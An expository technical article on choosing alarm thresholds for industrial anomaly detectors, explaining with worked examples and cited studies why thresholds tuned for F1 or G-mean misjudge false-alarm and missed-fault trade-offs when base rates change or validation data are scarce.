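# Alarm thresholds for industrial anomaly detection: why thresholds tuned for F1 fail in deployment, and how false alarms and missed faults are kept within limits

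## What does an alarm threshold do, and how is it usually chosen?

Industrial anomaly detection is the use of software to spot unusual behaviour in a plant from its sensor readings, such as a pump drawing more current than its flow explains or a valve that an intruder has opened over the network. Most detectors learn from records of normal operation, because faults are rare and few plants keep labelled examples of them. At each moment the detector produces an anomaly score, which is higher when the readings look less like normal operation. Somebody has to choose the alarm threshold, which is how high the score must go before an alarm sounds in the control room. The threshold is often the last thing anyone sets, and it determines both how many alarms the people on shift must deal with and how many faults are missed.

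### From sensor readings to an alarm

For industrial control systems, the computers that run physical plant, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write the chain as a few short formulas. At time $t$ a model $F$ takes in recent readings $X_t$ and predicts what the sensors should show. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives the residual, with one value per sensor. A scoring rule $g$ turns the residuals, sometimes with their history, into the score $s_t$, and the alarm $a_t$ switches on when the score passes the threshold $\tau$:

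$$\hat{y}_t = F(X_t), \qquad r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad s_t = g(r_1, \dots, r_t), \qquad a_t = 1 \text{ if } s_t > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Suppose a level sensor reads 812 mm where the model predicted 800, a residual of 12 mm. If that sensor's residuals normally have a standard deviation of 4 mm, this one is three standard deviations out and deserves attention; if the standard deviation is 20 mm, it is noise. The scoring rule adjusts for this scatter and combines the residuals from dozens of sensors into one number. A simple rule rescales each sensor to a common unit, then averages the squared residuals over all sensors. Shi and colleagues use a rule based on the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how the sensors' residuals normally move together. Many detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress the readings and rebuild them. Their residual is the measurement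 minus the rebuilt value, and the later steps are the same.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, crossed ten models with four scoring functions and found that the choice of scoring function often mattered more than the choice of model. A threshold therefore belongs to a particular model with a particular scoring function, and an engineer can't use a threshold of 0.109 on one detector as a guide for setting the next. Changing how a trained model is run can also affect its threshold. In *NV-Tesseract-AD*, which describes a detector from the chip maker NVIDIA, Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) swapped in a faster way of computing the reconstructions. The change interacted with the thresholding, and they concluded that engineers must validate the two together.

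### Four outcomes, and the rates that follow

Each decision has one of four outcomes. If the detector flags a sample, the result is a true positive (TP) when the sample is faulty and a false positive (FP), here called a false alarm, when it is normal. If the detector does not flag the sample, the result is a false negative (FN), here called a missed fault, when the sample is faulty and a true negative (TN) when it is normal. All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

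| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of normal samples that the detector flags |
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of faulty samples that the detector flags |
| Missed-fault rate | FN / (TP + FN) | one minus the detection rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged samples that are truly faulty |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | share of all samples that are faulty |
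| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate |
| G-mean | √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)) | geometric mean of the shares of faulty and of normal samples that the detector gets right |

The denominators deserve a second look, because people confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. The false-alarm rate divides by the normal samples, of which a plant has a great many. Precision divides by the alarms, and so it is much closer to what an operator experiences: of the last ten alarms, how many were real? Writing $\pi$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $A$ for the false-alarm rate, the link between them is

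$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)A}$$

### A worked example

Suppose a detector makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. In normal operation, its scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1). During a fault, the mean rises to 3 and the scores follow N(3,1). A threshold $t$ then gives a false-alarm rate of $1 - \Phi(t)$ and a detection rate of $\Phi(3 - t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1).

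| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms in a fault-free day | Detection rate | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 457 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 192 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 66 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 18 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 0.7 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 cuts false alarms by about 62 a day, but the share of faulty samples the detector misses rises from a sixth to a half. Any change of threshold in the table reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both, an engineer has to move the two bell curves further apart, with a better model, a better scoring rule or more evidence per decision.

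If a fault lasts a quarter of an hour during the day, 30 of the 2,880 samples are faulty and the base rate is about 1%. At a threshold of 2, the detector flags about 25 of those 30 samples and about 65 of the 2,850 normal ones. Precision is 25 out of 90, or 0.28. F1 is 0.42 and G-mean is 0.91. The two scores differ because the base rate affects F1 through precision but does not affect G-mean.

In real plants, scores close together in time tend to be similar, so false alarms often arrive in clumps. Many faults also build up slowly instead of jumping three standard deviations, as in the example. The example further assumes that the normal curve does not shift.

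The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn faulty sample scores higher than a randomly drawn normal one. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance. In the example the area is 0.983, yet none of the thresholds in the table would be acceptable to a shift supervisor.

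Some papers report the area without setting a threshold. For example, *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), which studies a simulated chemical plant, reports a mean area of 0.77 over twenty kinds of fault, ranging from 0.50 for a step in one feed temperature to 0.93 for random variation in the condenser's cooling water. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but an engineer who wanted to install this one would still have to choose a threshold.

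### How researchers pick the number

Without fault labels, the threshold has to be set from the scores alone. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the typical choice as the mean of the scores plus three standard deviations. *FourStat* (2026) describes two other families of methods, one using a high quantile of the scores on normal training data and the other using curves fitted to the extreme tail of those scores.

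Each of these rules implies a false-alarm rate, even if no one calculates it. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the validation errors. If later normal operation resembles the validation data, about 5% of normal samples will exceed that threshold. At one decision every 30 seconds, that makes 144 false alarms a day, or one every ten minutes on average. They were comparing two model designs on a simulator, so they did not have to consider operators' workload. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) instead starts with a target share of normal moments to flag, then searches for the quantile for each sensor that comes closest to that share.

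When labels exist, the usual rule is to try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1. The papers differ in which data they use for this search.

*From Patterns to Threats* (Ogunsusi, 2023), an article dated March 2023 that appeared as a preprint in November 2026, is a careful example of tuning a threshold for F1. Ogunsusi took 2.2 million records of network traffic from a testbed of internet-connected devices, 27.2% of them attacks, and split them at random into training, validation and test sets in the proportions 70:15:15. He trained an autoencoder on only the normal training records, then chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the 332,880 validation records, without using the test records. Over five training runs from different random starting points, the test results averaged a precision of 0.960, a detection rate of 0.735, an F1 of 0.833 and a false-alarm rate of 1.14%.

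F1 varied little across those five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.012, but the false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points, more than half its mean. On the 30-second schedule of the worked example, one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from about 16 false alarms a day to about 50, so tuning for F1 did not control the operators' workload. Ogunsusi acknowledges that the random split is also a weakness. The validation and test records come from the same sessions, with the same mix of attacks, so the test results give little indication of how the detector would perform in a different week or at a different site.

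The other case is the SAFARI-1 research reactor in South Africa. At the start of each operating cycle, staff push copper wires by hand into the reactor's assemblies, irradiate them at low power and measure the neutron flux along each wire. A badly inserted wire gives a distorted profile. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders built to detect such profiles. The anomaly is a faulty measurement, and the reactor may be healthy. The study used data from 92 cycles between 2009 and 2024, with one model for each of four fuel assemblies. Experts had sorted the cycles into normal and abnormal, with 16 to 31 abnormal ones per assembly.

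Kgolobe and colleagues trained each model on normal cycles and held out ten, six for validation and four for testing. To set the threshold, they computed the errors for all cycles, including the training cycles, tried cut-offs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the normal errors, and kept the one with the highest F1. They describe no check of the threshold on separate labelled cycles. The final F1 scores were 0.80 and 0.70 for two assemblies near the centre of the core, and 0.62 and 0.58 for two at its edge, where the signal is noisier. Even with thresholds chosen to maximise F1, the models missed between 27% and 50% of the abnormal profiles. For the edge assembly B3, F1 had ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 during earlier tuning of the model, well above its final score of 0.62.

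With so few abnormal cycles, it is hard to see an alternative, and the stakes are low. Each of the reactor's 26 fuel assemblies is measured once per cycle of 21 to 30 days, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one or two extra wire checks a cycle. In the worked example, the same rate produced an alarm every ten minutes. The workload depends on the number of decisions as well as the rate, so operators prefer to agree on an alarm budget, a number of false alarms per day or week.

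Other researchers choose the threshold using the test labels. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), every model gets the threshold that maximises its F1 on the test set, which the paper calls standard benchmarking protocol. This is a reasonable way to compare the quality of the models' scores, because a poor threshold rule could make a good model look bad. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026), Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues tested models on recordings from real factory machines. They optimised each model's threshold on the same 46 labelled runs they used to evaluate it, 22 of which were anomalous. The best type of model reached an average F1 of 0.991, but they state that the thresholds are not meant for deployment. *D2H-AD* (2026) instead uses the "best" point on the ROC curve, and usefully reports the false-alarm and missed-fault rates at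 that point alongside F1.

A hindsight F1 is an upper limit on what any fixed threshold could have scored on that recording. The gap between that limit and a real threshold's score is probably not small. When Gautam and colleagues ran their detector on ten families of data without tuning it to any of them, F1 reached 0.984 on one family but was much lower on others. They traced the low scores to how the threshold was set and found the model's reconstructions sound.

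### The plants behind the numbers

Much of the evidence on thresholds comes from three testbeds and a simulator. SWaT is a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 staged attacks. WADI, its sister testbed for water distribution, has 123 sensors and actuators, and iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. *HAI 1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced HAI, which uses a simulator to join the control systems of a turbine, a boiler and a water-treatment unit. The Tennessee Eastman process, published by Downs and Vogel in 1993, simulates a whole chemical plant with 52 variables and has 20 kinds of fault in the version that Ammar Khodja and colleagues use.

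The faults on the three testbeds are therefore attacks that researchers staged, many of them in a short time. Anomalies make up 4.65% of the SWaT test data and 5.76% of the WADI test data in the versions that Garg and colleagues prepared. By comparison, a plant that has one fifteen-minute fault a month has a base rate of about 0.03%.

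## What does a threshold tuned for F1 or G-mean optimise?

Lowering a threshold slightly triggers alarms for samples that scored just below it. Some of these samples are faulty, which raises the detection rate, and others are normal, which adds false alarms. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the exact condition under which this trade-off increases F1.

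### The condition for the best F1

The derivation is easiest through a close relative of F1, the Jaccard index $J$. It takes all the samples that are faulty, flagged or both, and gives the share that are both:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

$J$ rises whenever F1 rises, so the same threshold maximises both. The sum TP + FN is the number of faulty samples, which no threshold can change. Flagging a slice with $u$ faulty samples and $v$ normal ones therefore adds $u$ to the top of the fraction and $v$ to the bottom:

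$$J_{\text{new}} = \frac{TP + u}{TP + FN + FP + v}$$

The fraction goes up exactly when $u/v$ is larger than the old $J$, much as a pupil's average goes up only when the next mark beats it. Now let $p(s \mid \text{fault})$ and $p(s \mid \text{normal})$ be the densities of the score among faulty and normal samples, and $\pi$ the base rate. In a thin slice around the score $s$, $u$ is proportional to $\pi\,p(s \mid \text{fault})$ and $v$ to $(1-\pi)\,p(s \mid \text{normal})$. The rule with the best F1 therefore flags $s$ when

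$$\frac{\pi \, p(s \mid \text{fault})}{(1-\pi)\, p(s \mid \text{normal})} \ge J$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard index of that best rule. The left-hand side is the odds that a sample with score $s$ is faulty. If those odds rise with the score, the rule comes down to a single threshold.

Some detectors output calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of samples given a probability of 0.3 are faulty. For a probability $q$, the condition is $q/(1-q) \ge J$, which rearranges to $q \ge F_1/2$. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5.

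The threshold that maximises F1 is half the detector's best achievable F1, so it depends on how well the detector performs. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 flags a sample only when the chance of a fault is at least 45%, while a worse detector on the same pump, with a best F1 of 0.4, needs only 20%. The threshold also depends on the other samples in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a sample with a fault probability of 0.1 is flagged if it is the most likely fault in its batch, but in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, it would need a probability above a third.

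Lipton and colleagues proved that when a detector gives every sample the same score, flagging everything maximises the expected F1. They saw this in practice when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853 subjects, using a separate F1 threshold for each term. The model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, so their thresholds fell close to zero, and the system attached "Platypus" and a few other rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. An engineer who tunes one threshold per type of fault runs the same risk. The chemical-plant detector of Ammar Khodja and colleagues did no better than chance at detecting a step change in one feed temperature, and a threshold tuned for F1 on that fault alone would probably flag most of the day's samples.

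### Rules that fix the trade-off in advance

Two older rules do not use $J$. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the cost-based rule, which compares the expected costs of flagging and not flagging a sample. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed faulty sample costs $c$, and correct decisions cost nothing, flagging minimises the expected cost when the odds of a fault are at least $1/c$. The costs need not be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

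The Neyman–Pearson rule caps the false-alarm rate and maximises the detection rate under that cap. If higher scores mean higher odds of a fault, the threshold is the score that normal samples exceed at the permitted rate. In the worked example, a cap of about four false alarms a day puts the threshold at 3.0, regardless of how the fault scores are distributed.

To use either rule, the user must first decide what errors cost the plant or what error rate is acceptable. Tuning for F1 skips that decision, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults depends on the validation data.

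### One threshold, two base rates

In the worked example, normal scores follow N(0,1) and scores during a fault follow N(3,1). The likelihood ratio at a score $s$, which is the fault density divided by the normal density, is $e^{3s - 4.5}$. Suppose 12% of the validation samples are faulty, which is between the shares in the SWaT test data and Ogunsusi's network traffic.

The best F1 is then at a threshold of about 2.06. The likelihood ratio there is 5.3, and multiplying by 0.12/0.88 gives odds of 0.72. The detector flags 82.8% of faulty samples and 1.99% of normal ones. $J$ is therefore 0.12 × 0.828 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.0199), which is also 0.72, as it should be at the best F1. F1 is 0.84, precision is 85%, and the detector raises about 57 false alarms on a fault-free day.

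Suppose the same detector is installed in a plant where one sample in 1,000 is faulty, roughly one fifteen-minute fault every ten days. If the scores of normal and faulty samples are distributed as before, the detection rate is still 83% and there are still 57 false alarms a day, but precision drops to 4% and F1 to 0.08. When only the base rate changes, Elkan's formula corrects a probability by dividing its odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones. By this formula, the chance that a sample scoring exactly 2.06 is faulty falls from 42% in validation to 0.5% in the plant.

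If the engineer had tuned for F1 at the plant's base rate, the threshold would have been 3.35. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) tabulates this case, two bell curves three standard deviations apart, and gives a likelihood ratio of 258.47 at the best threshold, which corresponds to a score of 3.35. The table below repeats the calculation for four base rates. Its last column depends on the cost rule above and is explained further down.

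| Base rate | Threshold with the best F1 | Detection rate | False alarms in a fault-free day | Best F1 | False alarms that one missed sample is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.06 | 83% | 57 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 2.77 | 59% | 8 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.35 | 36% | 1.2 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 3.88 | 19% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 8.0 |

When one sample in 1,000 is faulty, the operators get about one false alarm a day and the detector misses 64% of faulty samples. The share of faults it misses entirely can be lower, because a fifteen-minute fault gives it 30 chances to raise an alarm. In real plants, though, successive scores are correlated, so those chances are worth much less than 30 independent ones.

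Holzmann and Klar also measured the effect on 150,000 real credit records, in which 6.7% of borrowers had fallen seriously behind on payments. They randomly removed four-fifths of those cases, which lowered the base rate to 1.4% without changing the remaining records, and looked for the best thresholds again. The detection rate at the best F1 fell from 50% to 21% for a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) and from 31% to 15% for logistic regression. They picked these thresholds on the test data itself, so the figures describe the best F1 on that data and don't predict performance on new borrowers.

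### The G-mean condition contains no base rate

G-mean, which *The Dutch Draw* (2022) traces to work by Kubat and colleagues in 1998, behaves differently. Maximising it is the same as maximising $D(1 - A)$, with $D$ the detection rate and $A$ the false-alarm rate as before. Raise the threshold a little from $s$, and $D$ falls at the rate $p(s \mid \text{fault})$ while $1 - A$ grows at the rate $p(s \mid \text{normal})$. The product stops growing when

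$$p(s \mid \text{fault})\,(1 - A) = p(s \mid \text{normal})\, D$$

or, rearranged,

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{fault})}{p(s \mid \text{normal})} = \frac{D}{1 - A}$$

The G-mean does not depend on the base rate $\pi$, so a validation set with 12% faults and one with 0.1% lead to the same threshold, apart from sampling noise.

In the worked example that threshold is 1.5, halfway between the two means. There $D$ and $1 - A$ are both 93.3%, so their ratio is 1, as is the likelihood ratio. The false-alarm rate is 6.7%, or about 192 false alarms a day. The threshold falls halfway because the example is symmetric. *Instance Selection Improves Geometric Mean Accuracy* (2018) gives a case with two flat, overlapping distributions where the best boundary is at 5, although the larger density switches from one class to the other at 3. The condition holds there as well, with both sides equal to 7/9.

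A threshold tuned for G-mean stays the same when the base rate changes, because the calculation ignores how many normal samples there are. But in a plant that runs normally almost all the time, normal samples produce nearly all the alarms. At one faulty sample in 1,000, a threshold of 1.5 gives a precision of 1.4%.

### What a missed fault is worth

Under the cost-based rule, any threshold on the odds implies a relative cost for the two errors: flagging a sample when the odds reach $1/c$ treats one missed faulty sample as equal to $c$ false alarms. Matching this to the F1 condition gives $c = 1/J$, or $2/F_1 - 1$. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, proved the matching result for finite data and any family of classifiers. The classifier with the best F1, $F^*$, minimises total cost when a miss costs $1 - F^*/2$ and a false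 alarm costs $F^*/2$. They also found that training a classifier with those costs can beat thresholding an ordinary one. A detector that learns from normal data alone can't be trained this way, so its threshold alone must set the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

With 12% faults in validation, the threshold tuned for F1 treats missing a faulty sample as about as bad as 1.4 false alarms. That is far too low for a leak in a high-pressure line, and may be too high for a slightly worn filter. Ogunsusi's average F1 of 0.833 gives about the same ratio. In the SAFARI-1 reactor study, the F1 of 0.80 for one assembly near the centre of the core equates a missed bad wire profile with about 1.5 false alarms, and the F1 of 0.58 at the edge equates it with about 2.4. The ratio is higher at the edge because the signal there is noisier, regardless of how much a bad reading there matters.

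For G-mean the price is

$$c = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{1-A}{D}$$

which in the worked example is simply the number of normal samples per faulty one. It is 7.3 in the validation set and 999 in the plant with one faulty sample in 1,000. The threshold hasn't moved, but the valuation behind it has grown by a factor of 136.

A good threshold should rise as faults become rarer, because each alarm is then more likely to be false. If a missed sample really is worth 1.4 false alarms, the right threshold at one fault in 1,000 is 3.69, which is even higher than the F1 threshold and flags only 24% of faulty samples. If the plant's engineers instead decide that a missed sample is as bad as 50 false alarms, the right threshold is 0.86 on the validation set and 2.5 in the plant, where it gives 18 false alarms a day and flags 69% of faulty samples. Neither F1 nor G-mean gives a threshold close to this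 at either base rate. The problem with tuning for F1 is that the detector's score on a particular dataset determines how many false alarms a missed sample is worth, and the people who have to deal with the alarms never see that number.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, takes a harder line against moving thresholds. He writes mainly about credit defaults and financial crises, and argues that a measure whose best threshold drifts to an extreme as events get rarer is unfit for setting alarms at all. He anticipates the objection that fixed costs justify the drift. In his reply, the cost of missing an event in high-stakes settings grows as the event gets rarer, roughly in proportion to $1/\pi$. He proposes a measure of his own,

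$$M = \frac{D}{\alpha A + (1 - \alpha)}$$

in which the institution sets $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to express its tolerance for false alarms.

Making the tolerance a matter of policy seems right, but the $1/\pi$ assumption is harder to accept for a plant. A seized bearing costs the same to replace whether bearings seize monthly or once a decade. Rare faults are often the severe ones, but the engineer can include that severity in the price directly. The measure also hides the price. Maximising it gives a condition on the likelihood ratio that, as with G-mean, doesn't include the base rate, so the same $\alpha$ implies a price about ten times higher when faults are ten times rarer. Holzmann and Klar offer modified versions of F1 with a ceiling on the likelihood ratio and a similar parameter to set. They consider a threshold that ignores the base rate altogether, as the G-mean threshold does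 in the worked example, typically undesirable.

### Comparing detectors

F1 and G-mean are easier to defend for comparing two detectors than for setting an alarm threshold. Despite their findings about F1, Lipton and colleagues accept that choosing among competing systems sometimes requires a single number, though they think reporting precision and recall together is more informative. If two detectors run on the same test data, with the same base rate and the same way of choosing thresholds, the one with the higher best F1 offers a better balance between false alarms and missed faults, given the relative weight F1 implies for each.

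Comparisons based on F1 quickly become unreliable when the base rate changes. In *Anomaly Detection*, Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) ran a one-class support vector machine, a standard detector, 100 times on each of three public datasets, changing only how they split the data and set the threshold. Putting all the anomalies and a smaller share of the normal samples in the test set raises its base rate. On KDD Cup, a set of network-intrusion records, the changes to the split and threshold raised F1 from 0.102 to 0.971. The last step, from 0.940, came from picking the threshold in hindsight. The area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.735 and 0.737 throughout. They recommend comparing detectors by that area instead of F1.

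*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that even the ranking of two detectors can reverse under measures based on precision when the share of faults changes. For example, suppose a sensitive detector flags 90% of faulty samples and 2% of normal ones, while a cautious one flags 60% and 0.1%. With 12% faults, the sensitive detector has the higher F1, 0.88 to 0.75. With one fault in 1,000, the cautious one does, 0.46 to 0.08. The sensitive detector has the higher G-mean in both cases, 0.94 to 0.77, although it would give operators 58 false alarms a day and the cautious one would give them three.

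An F1 score from a fault-rich test can be corrected even after a detector has been published or bought. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends recalculating precision for the real base rate, and then F1 from that precision. This takes only the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the formula for precision given earlier, but it assumes that the scores of normal and faulty samples are distributed the same way in the plant as in the test, which is often untrue. When the cost of a miss hasn't been settled, an engineer can use decision curve analysis, an established method in clinical research that plots the outcome against the threshold, to see over what range of costs each detector performs best. Some who use the method criticise the Brier score, the mean squared error of a model's probabilities, because they think it fails to reflect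 how useful a model is in practice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) responds by showing that a rescaled decision curve, averaged with suitable weights, is equivalent to familiar scores of that kind.

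## How much does a good validation score prove?

The calculations so far assumed that the score distributions were known. In practice, an engineer has only a validation set from which to estimate F1 at each candidate threshold. By chance, some of these estimates are too high and others too low. Picking the threshold with the highest estimate favours those whose F1 was overestimated, so the chosen threshold usually scores lower on new data than it did in validation. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win.

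### The best of many thresholds

The clearest measurement comes from medicine, where researchers choose a cut-off on a questionnaire much as an engineer chooses an alarm threshold. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled the answers of 44,503 people, 4,541 of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in it was 8, judged by the detection rate plus the share of healthy people correctly cleared, a measure closely related to G-mean. They then randomly drew 1,000 small studies at each of four sizes and found the best cut-off within each study.

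In studies with 100 participants, about ten of them depressed, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and the reported detection rates averaged 6.4 percentage points above the population's 80.4%. With 1,000 participants, the cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11 and the excess fell to 1.8 points. When every study used a cut-off of 8, fixed in advance, the average detection rate was within a point of the true one at all four study sizes. The bias came from using the same people to choose the cut-off and to measure how well it worked.

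F1 is especially prone to this problem, according to Lipton and colleagues. Their example is a detector whose scores are pure noise. As the F1 theorem implies, the best policy for such a detector is to flag everything, which gives an F1 of about $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ at base rate $\pi$. Now take a threshold so high that it flags only the top-scoring sample out of $n$. With probability $\pi$ that sample happens to be faulty, and F1 is then about $2/(2+\pi n)$. The lucky threshold beats flagging everything whenever

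$$n < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi^2}$$

Below that limit, collecting more samples does not make the accident any less likely. Other high thresholds can also be chosen by accident. With 100,000 samples and a base rate of 0.1%, a threshold that flags the top 900 samples or fewer scores higher than the correct threshold if it catches even one fault, and the top 900 contain a fault about 60% of the time. Tuning for accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is safer because the chance of picking the wrong threshold shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate, whatever the base rate.

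At a base rate of 1%, the limit is 9,900 samples, or three and a half days at one decision every 30 seconds. At 0.1% it is nearly a year, and at 0.01% it is 95 years. Lipton and colleagues simulated the effect with a million samples per run and 10,000 runs for each base rate. As the base rate fell, the chosen thresholds went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing, although flagging everything was the right answer at every base rate.

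Even a detector worth installing may be little better than noise for a single type of fault, as the article tagger was for "Platypus".

### Thousands of samples, fourteen faults

Lipton and colleagues' limit assumes independent samples, but samples from the same fault are far from independent. If a detector catches a leak at 10:00, it will probably still detect it at 10:01. The effective number of faults is therefore closer to the number of fault events than to the number of faulty samples.

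Garg and colleagues' version of the WADI test data contains about 10,000 faulty samples but only 14 events. Suppose a detector catches 12 of the 14 events. Its detection rate is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 98%. Treating the 10,000 samples as independent would shrink that interval to less than one percentage point either side of the estimate. Even if the detector caught all 14 events, its true missed-fault rate could still be 19%.

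The shortage of events also affects the area under the ROC curve. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, gave random scores to 250 recordings, each with a single anomaly, and compared the results with the best of six real detectors. One random attempt reached 90% of the best detector's area on 4% of the recordings. The best of 11 random attempts did so on a quarter of them, and the best of 41 on 60%. Researchers who publish the best of several runs with different random starting points benefit from the same luck.

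Most of these events are also staged. In five of the seven datasets that Garg and colleagues used, people had deliberately disturbed a system running in a steady state. The other two contain spacecraft anomalies that experts labelled from reports of real operations. People can only stage faults they have thought of, and a staged fault may not look like a natural one.

At the SAFARI-1 reactor, the badly inserted wires were real mistakes, but there were few of them and the labels were uncertain. For the edge assembly H3, Kgolobe and colleagues got F1 scores from 0.36 to 0.76 in five-fold cross-validation. Some of the profiles that the models misjudged were unclear even to the experts. Kgolobe and colleagues suggest removing such cases from the data. That would make the training data cleaner, but a score computed without the ambiguous profiles would overstate performance in use, where such profiles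 will still occur.

### Picking the detector as well as the threshold

Engineers often compare several detectors on the same validation set, which adds another round of picking the best. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, measured the effect with simulated data, where the true answer is known. Healthy samples came from three clusters and faulty ones lay scattered around a sphere, with two features in the easy version of the problem and ten in the hard one. Even an ideal detector built from the true distributions of healthy and faulty samples, with its false-alarm rate held at 1%, missed 7.4% of faults in the easy version and 15% in the hard one.

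They trained 14 detectors on between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, of which 0.5% were faulty. They scored each detector by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and scores the remaining fifth, repeating until every fifth has been scored. With 1,000 samples, only five were faulty, so each fold had one faulty sample to score. They then retrained each detector on all the training data and tested it on 40,960 new samples, half of them faulty. The table shows the change in the area under the ROC curve from validation to test, in percentage points, as a range covering 95% of the simulations. "Best of 14" is the detector with the highest validation score in each simulation. The nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a sample by its distance from known healthy ones, is included as an example of a detector chosen in advance.

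| Faulty samples in training data | Two features, best of 14 | Two features, nearest neighbour | Ten features, best of 14 | Ten features, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −47.6 to +1.6 | −2.6 to +6.7 | −13.1 to +1.5 | −4.4 to +12.2 |
| 10 | −12.6 to +1.5 | −1.8 to +6.9 | −9.4 to +2.4 | −3.0 to +6.8 |
| 25 | −5.2 to +1.5 | −1.7 to +3.7 | −4.1 to +1.5 | −2.4 to +3.6 |
| 50 | −3.7 to +1.3 | −1.5 to +2.5 | −2.2 to +2.1 | −1.8 to +3.0 |

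The nearest-neighbour detector's score was about as likely to rise as to fall between validation and test data. The detector with the best validation score usually did worse on the test data, and with five faults its score sometimes dropped sharply. Complicated detectors were more likely to come first in validation by luck. With ten features and five faults, XGBOD, which feeds the outputs of several simple detectors into a trained classifier, came first in validation in 14% of simulations but almost never on the test data.

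Detectors trained only on healthy data did best when there were fewer than about 20 faulty samples, and those that learn from fault labels caught up at around 30 to 50. Extra healthy samples rarely changed the ranking. The more worrying result for threshold setting is that validation predicted the missed-fault rate, which affects the plant directly, much less accurately than it predicted the area under the curve.

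These conditions are optimistic because every faulty sample in the simulation was an independent draw, so 50 samples were 50 separate faults. The test faults also came from the same distribution as the training faults.

### Tuning on the test labels

In visual inspection, a detector scores photographs of products and rejects those above a threshold. Many published methods choose that threshold using the labels of the test images in MVTec AD, a public set of images covering 15 kinds of object and surface. To see how much such thresholds depend on the labels, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), in *The Threshold Paradox*, tuned on only some of the defective test images and then scored the full test set, including the faults left out of tuning.

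Thresholds tuned on a tenth of the defects missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws. Leaving out whole types of defect did more harm. For floor tiles, a threshold tuned on all types gave perfect detection, but one tuned without two similar kinds of surface damage missed 28 of 30 anomalies.

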